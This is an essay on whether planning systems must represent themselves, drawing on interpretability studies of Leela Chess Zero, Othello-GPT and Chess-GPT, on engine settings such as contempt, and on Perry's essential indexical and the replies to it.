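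The network encodes these moves, and Cruz's probes located them for both sides with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. The opponent's 4th move was harder to read than the solver's 5th, even though it comes sooner. A network that gives its own side's plans more weight than the opponent's might seem to have the beginnings of a self.

Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why and suggest two possible reasons. One is that the opponent's move is usually obvious in their puzzles. They kept only puzzles where the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least a 50% chance but had difficulty with the solver's own moves, so the two sides' moves differed in difficulty before anyone looked inside Leela. If a reply is that easy to find, Leela may be able to recover it from the rest of the board after a patch.

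They also suggest that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. In the two-move example, the player chose B because the opponent's best reply to it was worth only 0.2. If a patch erased that reply, the opponent would be left with one worth 0.1, so B's value would rise from −0.2 to −0.1 and the player would choose it with more confidence. The experiments measured damage as a fall in the probability of the right move, so they would show none here.

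Erasing one of the player's own later moves can have the opposite effect. Suppose the reply to B is worth 0.2 to the opponent because the player has a strong answer to it. Without that answer, the reply might be worth 0.9, which would lower B's value to −0.9 and make A the better choice. The knight sacrifice on g6 depends on a later move in the same way, since without the rook's move to h4 White has given away a knight.

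In the example, erasing the reply worth 0.6 would raise A from −0.6 to 0.1, and the player would switch to A. Researchers could test for the same effect by collecting positions where only one reply refutes a tempting move and that reply is hard to find. They could then patch the reply's target square and measure whether the tempting move becomes more likely. If it did, the opponent's moves would also affect the choice, and existing tests would have missed this because they patched replies to good moves.

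Cruz's results on the attention head L12H12 also bear on the asymmetry. The head responds to which of three consecutive moves share a square, largely regardless of whether they are moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. In some puzzles it carries information from the 5th move directly to the 1st, and in others from the 5th to the 3rd. There are exceptions, such as one group of five-move puzzles in which the head draws on the 3rd move although the pattern predicts the 5th.

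But all these triples start with a move by the solver, so they show that the head is insensitive to the turn number, not that it is insensitive to whose move it is. Testing the latter would require a triple that starts with the opponent's move, such as moves 2 to 4. In puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, Jenner and colleagues also cut the link from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd's, which had even less effect than cutting the link from the 3rd to the 1st. The head seems to help choose the move of the player at the root. The network may therefore separate that player's moves from the opponent's throughout a line, whereas the search repeats one rule from alternating viewpoints.

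That separation is still between roles. Choosing a move for one side requires considering what that side could do later and how the other side could stop it. A coach recommending a move to a pupil has to treat the pupil's later moves and the opponent's replies just as differently, even though the coach plays none of them. If the asymmetry reflected a self, it should depend on who is playing the side, even in the same position. The copy of Leela in these experiments receives only the current board, which doesn't identify the player. The requirements of choosing a move therefore explain the asymmetry better.

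### Settings for a weaker opponent

Assuming that both sides play equally well can lead to worse results when they don't. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a piece. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports results for Leela playing without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the usual search, its win rate rose to 35.25% at 800 positions per move, then fell to 25.40% as the search grew longer. This is probably because a longer search comes closer to finding the opponent's best replies, and against those a player without a queen usually loses whatever it does. In practice, it does better to choose a move that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly. A modified search raised the win rate at 800 positions to 57.81%.

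Chess programmers have long had a cruder remedy called *contempt*, a setting that makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes Leela Chess Zero's version, which adjusts the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss for a given difference in Elo rating. Suppose a quiet move leads to a certain draw, worth 0, and a complicated one is worth −0.05 between equal players. If the adjustment raises the complicated move's value to 0.10, the engine will choose it. The adjustment affects the search but not the network's move probabilities, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions.

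Contempt makes the program's evaluation of a position depend on which side Leela is playing. In "play" mode, the program detects Leela's side and applies the rating difference from that side's perspective. If Leela changes from White to Black, the assumed advantage moves to Black, and the values in the tree change even though the position is the same. The advantage stays with Leela's side from move to move, while the label for the player to move alternates.

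Leela gets the rating difference from its settings rather than estimating it from the opponent's play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, operators can enter one value, or a list of values that the program matches against the opponent's name. Otherwise the program uses a default, which some graphical interfaces supply as an estimate of Leela's rating advantage over the current opponent.

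The contempt value can be a representation even though an outsider supplies it, just as the width field would still represent the van if a mechanic typed in the number. When an interface supplies an honest estimate for a particular game, the value represents a fact about Leela, which is how much stronger it is than its opponent. The value would fall if operators installed a weaker network and the interface updated its estimate. Changing the value changes the choice of move, and the value could be false, for example if a grandmaster were playing under a beginner's name. If the planner is the whole engine, the value therefore passes all three questions, though the fact it represents is a relation between two players. Elo ratings are always relative in this way because, as the Stockfish FAQ notes, they depend heavily on the pool of opponents.

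But the same field often represents something else, or nothing. For analysing a game between two people, the developers recommend entering the difference between the players' ratings, which has nothing to do with Leela's strength. For playing without a knight, they first suggested a contempt of 250 and an assumed rating of 2700. In the later *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the operators of a bot had settled on 450 and 3300 after several changes. If they chose these values because the bot played well with them, a value far from the true rating difference wouldn't be a mistake, and the setting is more like a tuning parameter than a belief about the opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) also explains that a given contempt value has less influence when the assumed rating is higher. For the final of one engine championship, Leela Chess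 Zero lists an assumed rating of 3600 and a contempt of zero.

Stockfish's contempt setting was further from a description of the players. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018) reproduces a note by Stéphane Nicolet, one of Stockfish's developers, setting the default to 20 centipawns, or a fifth of a pawn, to stop the engine from simplifying too quickly when it was slightly behind. Against a version about 130 Elo points weaker, contempt gained up to 30 points at a setting of 40 centipawns. But the default was the same against stronger and weaker opponents, so it carried no information about either. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021) records that Nicolet removed the option that year because the developers had failed to make contempt work with Stockfish's neural evaluation, and Stockfish continued to plan moves without it.

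A less conspicuous setting of Leela's is a clearer case of self-representation. The engine calibrates its adjustments using a figure for how often its network predicts a draw from the starting position. The developers tell operators to get this figure by running the network, then enter it themselves. The default is 50%, but the figure for several strong networks was about 58%. If an operator installs a new network and forgets to update the setting, the engine has a false number about one of its own parts, and when the adjustments are on, that number can affect which move it plays.

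The engine uses the numerical setting, but a person has to keep it accurate. The network has no access to the setting. If we count only the network as the planner, the setting is a record that someone else keeps about the network.

### Managing the clock

An engine playing against a clock benefits from keeping track of its own limits, though here too it relies partly on its operators. By default, Leela subtracts 200 milliseconds from its available time to allow for slow connections and communication between programs. Stockfish has a similar setting called Move Overhead. If the connection is slower than the setting allows, the engine may lose on time. As with the van's width, whether the setting is then wrong about the planner depends on whether the connection counts as part of the planner.

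Leela also uses smart pruning, which stops spending time on moves that cannot become the best one before the search has to end. Suppose the leading move has 5,000 visits, the runner-up has 3,000, and one second remains. If the engine can examine 1,000 positions per second, the runner-up can't catch up, and the search can stop. At 3,000 positions per second, the runner-up could still catch up. Under a time limit, Leela therefore needs to estimate how fast it is searching, presumably from its speed so far.

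This estimate is like the number stored by the route-finder in the earlier example, which records how many routes it can check per second. It varies with the computer, even for the same position. Lowering it can make the engine stop early and play a different move. It can also be wrong, for instance when a program that was slowing the processor closes. If the computer counts as part of the planner, the estimate is a self-representation, and unlike contempt, it doesn't need an operator to keep it accurate.

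The estimate concerns how long to keep planning and is separate from the moves in the tree. AlphaZero's training searches needed no such estimate because each ended after 800 simulations, however long those took.

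## Perry's shopper: whether acting requires a thought about oneself

AlphaZero's search tree doesn't record which player AlphaZero is, yet the program still plays the move it selects. Many philosophers hold that people can't act this way, because a person must connect information to himself or herself before acting on it. The best-known argument for this view is John Perry's, and his example of a shopper gave Anderson and Perlis the idea for their leaking robot. If the argument works and applies to all planners, any planner that carries out its own plans must represent itself, whatever the plans contain.

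### The trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Finally he realised that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and rearranged the sack.

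Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief, as he would put it, was "I am making a mess", and it seems to explain why he stopped. Perry's puzzle is what the word "I" contributes. If he had come to believe "John Perry is making a mess", that would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. "De Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well if he believed he was de Gaulle. The real name looks like a better explanation only because we assume that people know who they are.

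Descriptions have the same problem. Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, the description wouldn't fit him, although his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

Dropping the description and letting the belief be directly about the man doesn't help. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which the shopper sees his reflection without recognising it as his own. He could point at it and say, truly, "He is making a mess," but he would then push his cart faster to catch up.

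Perry's second example concerns time. A professor who wants to be punctual believes all morning that a department meeting starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up. He gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain the change, because he has had it for hours. In a third example, a man who wrote a hiking guide is lost in the wilderness it describes, unsure which of three lakes he is looking at. Two lost campers could agree on every sentence in his guidebook and still disagree about where they are. Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is *locating beliefs*.

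The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) separates two arguments in these stories. The first is about ignorance. In an example by the philosopher David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Neither knows which god he is, so each still seems to have something to learn. The second argument is about differences in behaviour. Two hikers agree that a bear is attacking one of them, but the one under attack curls into a ball and the other runs for help. This argument matters more for planners because it concerns what a system does with its information.

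Perry considers treating "I am making a mess" as a claim that is true for some people at some times and false for others. But the other shoppers can believe that the claim was true for Perry in the supermarket without checking their own carts. He also considers facts that only he could grasp. He has no decisive argument against such facts, but he doesn't think the examples force anyone to accept them.

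Perry separates what a person believes from the *belief state* the person is in. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, which normally leads each of them to look in their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. Likewise, the professor believes the same thing about noon throughout, but he goes from thinking that the meeting will begin, to thinking that it is beginning, to thinking that it has begun. The appropriate action changes accordingly, from preparing to leaving to apologising.

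On this account, the mental state a person expresses with "I" contains no description of that person. Two shoppers can be in the same state, and whom it concerns depends on who is in it. The state explains what people do because it is connected to their actions.

### When a thought can leave the thinker out

Perry later argued that some thoughts don't need even this much. *Thought Without Representation* (1986) gives the example of someone in Palo Alto who looks out of the window and says "It is raining." The statement is true only if it is raining in Palo Alto, so the place is part of what the speaker says, but no part of the sentence refers to it. Perry calls the place an *unarticulated constituent* of the statement.

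Thoughts can work the same way. Perry imagines the inhabitants of Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anywhere else and have no name for their country. When one of them reports rain, the others close their windows and take umbrellas. They don't need to represent Z-land, because the only weather they deal with is Z-land's. If they began receiving weather reports from abroad, they would have to keep track of which reports were about Z-land.

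Perry applies this to the self. A woman who sees a cup and picks it up needs to know how far it is from her, but she can simply think that the cup is within reach. Her eyes and arm belong to the same body, so what she sees normally guides her own arm without a thought to connect the two. This is implicit self-relativity, and the route-finder that outputs "left, left, right" has it too.

An agent needs an explicit element standing for itself when its information might concern someone else. The trail of sugar on the floor could have come from anybody's sack, so Perry had to work out whose sack was torn before he could close the tear. If he had felt sugar running over his hand as he held the sack, he could have closed the tear without thinking about who was holding it. Anderson and Perlis's rescue robots similarly needed labels because they could all read one another's beliefs.

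The mirror example also shows a weakness in the three questions this reference applies to each case. Perry has an internal state that stands for the man in the mirror, who is Perry himself. The state varies with facts about him, such as which way he is walking, it changes his plan, and it could be wrong about him. All three answers are therefore yes, even though he takes the man for somebody else. A driverless van could make the same mistake if it stored the widths of forty vans, including its own, but used its own entry only to predict where "that van" would get stuck.

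Such states do represent the planner, but only by accident, and nobody who claims that planning requires self-representation has this in mind. We can exclude them by asking whether changing the state changes the plan *in the way that a fact about the planner should*. A torn sack in Perry's own cart is a reason for him to stop, but before he recognises himself, it only makes him hurry. Once he recognises himself, his belief passes all three questions in this stricter sense. It depends on whose sack is torn, it sends him to his own cart, and it would be false if the sack there were intact.

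### Explaining an action without "I"

In *Action without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) deny that action requires first-person beliefs. In their main example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that François believes that François is about to be shot, believes "I am François", infers "I am about to be shot", wants to avoid this, and ducks. Cappelen and Dever remove every step that contains "I". In their version, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, believes that François will be safe if he ducks, and so ducks. They hold that this explanation can be complete, and one possible action explained this way would refute the claim that all action requires first-person beliefs.

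A bystander might have the same beliefs as François and also want him to live, yet not duck. To explain the difference, Cappelen and Dever propose that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in the bystander's, so the same intention produces an action in François and none in the bystander. They offer this as a proof of concept and don't claim that people work this way.

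The philosopher Dilip Ninan objects that both people in such a case can perform the ordinary action of curling up, or ducking, but only one does. Cappelen and Dever reply that beliefs and desires alone don't determine who performs which type of action. Two people who share both might also differ in whether they do something dangerous, because one is braver or in a riskier place.

Stephan Torre, another critic, describes a case without the difference in ability. David's trousers catch fire while Susan watches. Unknown to her, her neurons have a wireless connection to David's motor cortex, so she could make him stop, drop and roll. Both have this action in their inventories, and they share the relevant impersonal beliefs and desires, but Susan doesn't perform it. Cappelen and Dever point out that people sometimes do things they believe they can't, such as finishing an ultramarathon. So David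 might roll without believing he can. He and Susan would then have the same first-person beliefs about their abilities and still act differently, so her not believing she can act wouldn't explain why she doesn't. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the difference lies in habit, since David is used to moving David's body and Susan isn't.

This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on habit to link information about David to David's muscles, which "I" was supposed to do. This is useful here because a habit can make that link without representing anyone. However, many of François's impersonal beliefs are about François, so removing "I" from the explanation removes the first-person perspective but not the representation of the agent.

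The same goes for Robbie the Robot, the example closest to an artificial planner. Robbie uses its sensors and GPS to build a map whose origin is the centre of the Earth. The map includes Robbie, labelled "R" and treated like any other object. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between R and the book, and moves the book to the table. Its designers then give it target maps, and it acts to make the world match them. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie acts without knowing which object on the map it is.

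But R passes the three questions. Its coordinates change when the robot moves, they determine the route to the book, and they can be wrong if the GPS drifts. R also differs from the shopper's thought about the man in the mirror, because the software uses R to steer Robbie's own motors. If a programmer swapped R's label with that of another robot, Robbie would plan its path from the wrong starting point. So a robot could act without a special first-person belief, but Robbie still has a self-representation. Cappelen and Dever would resist calling R first-personal on these grounds. They warn that if "first-personal" just means whatever suffices to produce action, the claim that action requires first-personal beliefs becomes true by definition.

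They also describe a simpler version, which is better evidence against the need for self-representation. If some of Robbie's arms are fixed in place, the software need only track the other objects and trigger a movement when one reaches certain coordinates. Those coordinates are where the arm is, but nothing in Robbie represents that fact. The programmers relied on the arm staying put, just as a programmer could delete narrow lanes from a map instead of storing the width of a van. If somebody moved the robot a metre to the left, it would grab at empty air without having a false belief about where it was.

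Cappelen and Dever call the mistake behind these examples the *overrepresentation fallacy*. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but it doesn't follow that the player has beliefs about tangents. Similarly, an action can depend on where the agent is without the agent representing where it is. People who infer self-representation from planning often make this mistake by treating everything a plan depends on as something the planner represents.

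### Which relations an agent has to represent

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan accepts that Perry's examples involve a special kind of thought but denies that it is indexical. An indexical's reference is fixed by a relation between the word and the thing it refers to, and knowing that relation often doesn't help you act. She imagines an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome." You know how Alvin is related to the word "I", since he wrote it, and how you are related to it, since you are holding the card, but you still don't know where he is. There is also no indexical for many of the relations that matter for acting, such as a box being too heavy for you or a shelf being within your reach.

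Millikan does think that she has a special way of thinking of herself, which she writes "@RM". It is special because it connects to her know-how, since the person it stands for is the only one she can move directly. But @RM always stands for her, so it would be more like a private name than an indexical. The important thing for Perry's purposes is how this name functions.

Millikan even suspects that people's intentions don't usually represent the people who have them. Someone who thinks "And now to bed" leaves out who is going to bed. She compares such intentions to the honeybee's dance, which indicates the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. A bee can vary the dance to indicate a different direction, but not a direction relative to the moon. The sun and the hive are built into how the dance works, and no separate part of it stands for them. Similarly, Millikan's intentions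 only ever guide Millikan, so they don't need to specify whom they are for. This is very close to Perry's point about Z-land, though she reaches it from a different theory of representation.

She treats the professor's "now" similarly. When he thinks that the meeting is starting, the time of the thought represents the time of the meeting, as a centimetre on a life-size drawing represents a centimetre. If he is mistaken and has the thought again an hour later, he represents a different time, even though no part of the thought stands for the time.

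Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, agrees with much of this but defends part of Perry's view. He claims that there are actions, including many common human ones, that nobody can perform without an *egocentric mental state*, the kind of state that people normally indicate by using "I", "here" or "now". He gives up the claim that indexicality itself is essential, and he leaves open whether a god outside space could act without such a state.

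Prosser imagines Smith and Jones facing each other, both wanting to raise Smith's arm. Smith can raise it at will, while Jones has to reach over and lift it. Smith also receives information through Smith's senses, and Jones doesn't. Prosser holds that an agent has to represent relations like these in a way available only to that agent. Knowing them as facts isn't enough, because Lewis's gods know every such fact about both of them and still can't use it.

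Prosser also explains why people act differently when they switch from "there" to "here". A traveller thinks of a distant town, "It rains constantly there." When she arrives, she thinks, "It rains constantly here," and opens her umbrella. Her belief about the town's weather hasn't changed. In his view, she now also believes that the town is where she is.

On all three positions, an agent with a body has to be sensitive to how it is related to its surroundings. The positions differ on whether it must represent those relations. The traveller example favours Prosser's view, because she learned about the rain before she arrived and had to connect it with her new location. Robbie's fixed arm counts against extending Prosser's claim to every machine that moves things, since the arm's sensitivity lies in how its builders set it up.

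Prosser's undemanding notion of belief makes the disagreement harder to settle. Roughly, he holds that a system believes something if assuming so helps to explain what it does. By that standard, one might say that the fixed arm believes a part is within reach. That may be a convenient way to predict what the arm will do, but it doesn't show whether any state inside the robot stands for the robot. Prosser says that his argument doesn't depend on whether the states are really beliefs, so he could accept a stricter word, but an engineer would still have to check whether the robot has such a state.

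### Baker's argument that machines can't act

In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines can't act because acting requires the ability to form intentions, which in turn requires an irreducible first-person perspective that machines lack. By "irreducible" she meant that the agent can think of itself as itself, without relying on a name or a description. If she is right, a computer that prints "I will do it" doesn't thereby intend anything.

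Robbie and Millikan's bedtime thought both cast doubt on the second premise. If an intention can guide its owner without representing its owner, it is unclear why forming one would require a first-person perspective. Baker could answer that such states only resemble intentions, and that full intentions belong to beings who can consider an action as their own and take responsibility for it. That might be a good account of responsibility, but it makes the premise true by narrowing what counts as an intention.

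Even if Baker's argument succeeds, it doesn't support the claim that planners represent themselves. AlphaZero searches through future moves and selects one. Baker's premises would imply that it doesn't act, but not that it contains a hidden self-representation or that its search isn't planning. An argument from planning to self-representation needs a premise about planning, and neither Baker nor Perry supplies one.

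### "Rook to h4" and "I will play rook to h4"

In the chess puzzle from the Leela experiments, a plan might include "the next move is rook to h4". This specifies a move and its place in the sequence, and it could guide anyone playing that side. "I will play rook to h4" also specifies who will make the move. If another player took over from the planner and made the same move, "I will play rook to h4" would be false, but "the next move is rook to h4" would still be true.

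The addition makes no difference for an engine playing an ordinary game by itself. The engine makes every move for its side, and the move its search selects is played directly, so it is like the Z-landers. To choose a move, it only needs the distinction between the mover's pieces and the opponent's, which the input already provides.

A team game can change this. In one form of chess, two partners take turns making moves for the same side, without consulting each other. A strong program, S, might be partnered with a weak one, W. One of them has to choose between a quiet move that wins 60% of the time and a knight sacrifice that wins only if its partner follows up with a difficult rook move. A table available to both programs records that S finds such moves 95% of the time and W 30%. The better choice depends on which program is choosing, even though the board and the table are the same in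 both cases. If S is choosing, W will have to find the rook move, so the sacrifice wins only 30% of the time and S should play the quiet move. If W is choosing, S will find the rook move 95% of the time, so W should sacrifice the knight.

The program can still do without "I" if the organisers provide a schedule that lists W for the follow-up move. It can look up W in the table and choose accordingly, so its choice has an impersonal explanation of the kind Cappelen and Dever defend. But suppose it has only the information that it is about to move and that the partners alternate. It then needs information about which program it is to work out whose entry to use. A stored label, "this program is S", would be enough. The label differs between the two programs even when the position is the same, it changes the choice of move, and it would be wrong if somebody installed W without updating it.

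The example makes Perry's condition more precise. A planner needs to represent itself only when it has to combine information it gets from its own position, such as "it is my turn", with information stored under a name or description, such as "S finds 95% of these moves". Perry's shopper had to connect the trail on the floor with the sack in his own cart in the same way. A planner that never has to combine the two kinds of information can plan many moves ahead without representing itself.

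The professor's "now" also has a counterpart in planning, mainly in carrying out a plan rather than making one. A van that computes its whole route before leaving needs to keep track of which turn comes next, perhaps with a counter that goes up by one at each junction. If the van misses a junction and the counter goes up anyway, the counter no longer matches how far the van has got, and the next "left" will take it down the wrong street. If the van and its program are one system, this counter is a small self-representation, even though the list of turns contains nothing about the van. AlphaZero doesn't need such a counter because it searches again before every move, starting from whatever position is on the board.

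## Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT: "mine", "yours" and the strength of the player

In the team game, the chess programs S and W each had to combine the fact that it was its turn with a record of each program's strength. Researchers have found something resembling both kinds of information in networks trained only on lists of moves. Othello-GPT encodes each disc on the board as "mine" or "yours", although nobody gave it those labels, and Chess-GPT encodes an estimate of the players' skill. If either encoding were about the network itself, it would be a self-representation that no engineer had designed.

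### A network trained on random games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips the trapped discs to the mover's colour.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so they contain no strategy (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*). The model is a transformer with eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. Its input is the list of squares played so far, without a board or any colours.

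Li's team trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the error rate of their two-layer probes as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did much worse, so the network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tried different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) compared the two sets of labels at every layer of another Othello-GPT. The table shows the percentage of squares the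 linear probes classified correctly.

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

A score of 75% is only slightly better than a probe could get by guessing the colour of every disc. Averaged over a game, slightly more than half the squares have a disc on them, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours would score about 73%. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little until we compare it with what simple inputs already predict.

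The linear probes failed on colour because colour depends on two facts at once. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is

c = m × t

A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but can't multiply m by t, so any weight on m that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's. A two-layer probe can compute the product, which is why Li's team could recover the colours.

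### One disc through three turns

Suppose a game begins with Black playing d3, White c3 and Black c4. The disc on d3 stays black, while each of the three moves flips the disc on d4.

| Last move | Next to move | Disc on d3 | Disc on d4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays d3 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| White plays c3 | Black | black, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| Black plays c4 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |

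The disc on d3 stays the same colour, but its label changes every turn because "mine" refers first to White's discs, then to Black's, then to White's again. The disc on d4 changes colour every turn, but it always belongs to the player who has just moved, so its label for the next player is always "yours".

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these labels. They took the direction a probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and added a multiple of it to the activations. After Black's first move in the example, White can play c3, c5 or e3. If an edit changes d4 from "yours" to "mine", c3 should become illegal, because White no longer has a black disc to trap on the diagonal through c3 and d4. The moves d2, d6 and f4 should become legal.

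Nanda and colleagues tested 1,000 positions and counted how many of the network's predictions disagreed with the legal moves on the altered board. Flipping a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The labels therefore strongly affect the predicted moves.

Hazineh and colleagues edited the "mine" and "yours" labels one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect on the predictions, even though the probes were almost at their most accurate there. A network with a single layer also encoded the labels, but editing them didn't produce the expected moves.

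### How the network stores the labels

A network could keep several copies of the board, including one that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for copies by training a probe for each square on the activations after layer 5. These probes reached 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the directions the probes used from the activations and trained new probes, which reached 33%, the accuracy of guessing among three equally likely answers.

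This is good evidence against a second linear copy of "mine" and "yours" in that layer. A linear probe for "mine" couldn't read a separate colour code, for the same reason that a linear probe for colour can't read "mine". But the 75% scores in the table are evidence against a linear colour code, which would have raised them. Both tests could have missed a nonlinear copy.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the labels on different squares have anything in common. A set of ordinary probes learns 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and scores a combination as

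score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for square s, f_c is the vector for "current player", "opponent" or "empty", and B is a matrix computed from the network's activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was 99% accurate and used just over half as many parameters as the ordinary probes. Edits based on this probe also changed the predicted moves as expected, even when the team altered several squares at once.

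That probe uses a single vector for "current player" across all 64 squares. This vector is the closest thing in Othello-GPT to the token "JP-B4" in the leaking robot's knowledge base. But "JP-B4" always refers to the same robot, whereas the vector refers to Black's discs on one turn and White's on the next. Lee and colleagues also do not claim that the network itself builds the board from these parts.

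The same coding appears in other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game at once, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for each variant, though somewhat less well than in networks trained on only one.

### No side, no goal and no opponent

Othello-GPT has a label for "mine", but nothing in its training data corresponds to a notion of itself as a player. It has no side, because it predicts Black's moves and White's moves with the same weights. It has no goal in the game, because losing moves and winning moves count equally in training. It has no opponent, because one random program made the moves for both players.

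Hazineh and colleagues explain the labels by saying that the model alternates between acting as White and acting as Black. This is convenient, but during training the model assigns probabilities to moves that the random program has already made, and doesn't act as either player.

The rules of Othello are a better explanation, which Hazineh and colleagues also mention. White can play c3 if c3 is empty, d4 is "yours" and e5 is "mine", and the same condition applies to Black. If the network represented colours instead, it would need a separate condition for each player and a check on whose turn it is. Singh and colleagues found many neurons that follow rules based on "mine" and "yours". In one layer, short decision trees whose conditions included "mine", "yours" and "empty" described 913 of the 2,048 neurons reasonably well. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern that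 makes a move legal, the move's probability fell about twice as far in positions with that pattern as in positions where a different pattern made the move legal.

Othello-GPT doesn't plan. It spreads its probability over the legal moves without favoring those that lead to better outcomes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests that some of its computation serves later predictions. The board was much harder to read from a "myopic" version, which training doesn't reward for computing things that are useful only later, although that version also trained less stably. But preparing for later predictions is different from choosing a move because of what it leads to. Since Othello-GPT has the "mine" and "yours" labels without planning, finding them in a planner is no evidence that planning produced a self.

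### What kind of viewpoint it is

Someone could accept all this and still object that the labels "mine" and "yours" depend on a point of view. A photograph of the board shows which discs are black and which are white, but not which are "mine". Lee and colleagues call the labelling "egocentric".

The labels "mine" and "yours" are relative to a role, that of the player about to move. An Othello rulebook can use the same viewpoint. In the instruction "Trap your opponent's discs between two of your own", "your" refers to whoever's turn it is and doesn't imply that the rulebook has discs.

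Othello-GPT's "mine" falls short of implicit self-relativity, because which discs it covers depends on the moves so far and on nothing about Othello-GPT. The plain route-finder's "left" does depend on its own van. Leela's input labels also follow the player to move, but they at least belong to an engine that usually plays one side.

We could give Othello-GPT a side by having it play Black against a person. On its own turns, "mine" would then pick out Black's discs. But a transformer of this type computes activations for every point in the list of moves, and the earlier activations remain available when it predicts the next move. Half of these earlier activations come from points where White was about to move, and they encode White's discs as "mine". If "mine" meant Othello-GPT, the network would be encoding both players as itself while choosing one move.

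A different training scheme might produce a "mine" label that follows the network's side rather than the turn. Engineers could train a network to win games against a random program, playing Black in some games and White in others, with a marker at the start to show which. On the opponent's turns, such a label would still mark the network's discs as "mine", whereas a label that follows the turn would mark the opponent's. This would be implicit self-relativity, because "mine" would always pick out the discs the network controls, but it wouldn't require an element that stood for the network.

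Judged by the three questions, the labels in the existing Othello-GPT are not a self-representation. For a given list of moves, they stay the same whatever the network's situation, such as whether it is playing a game or analysing one. Editing the labels does change the predicted moves. But if an edit labels d4 "mine" when the disc there is black and White is about to move, the resulting state is wrong about who owns that disc, not about the network.

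### Chess-GPT's estimate of skill

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which have no strong or weak players. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT on 16 million games that people had played on Lichess, to predict the next character in a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of their skill would help to predict the next move.

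The larger of his two networks has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It produces a legal move 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. It also encodes the board. Karvonen and colleagues later found a feature in a Chess-GPT network that detects when the player to move has a knight on f3, so the role-relative labels are not an artefact of random play.

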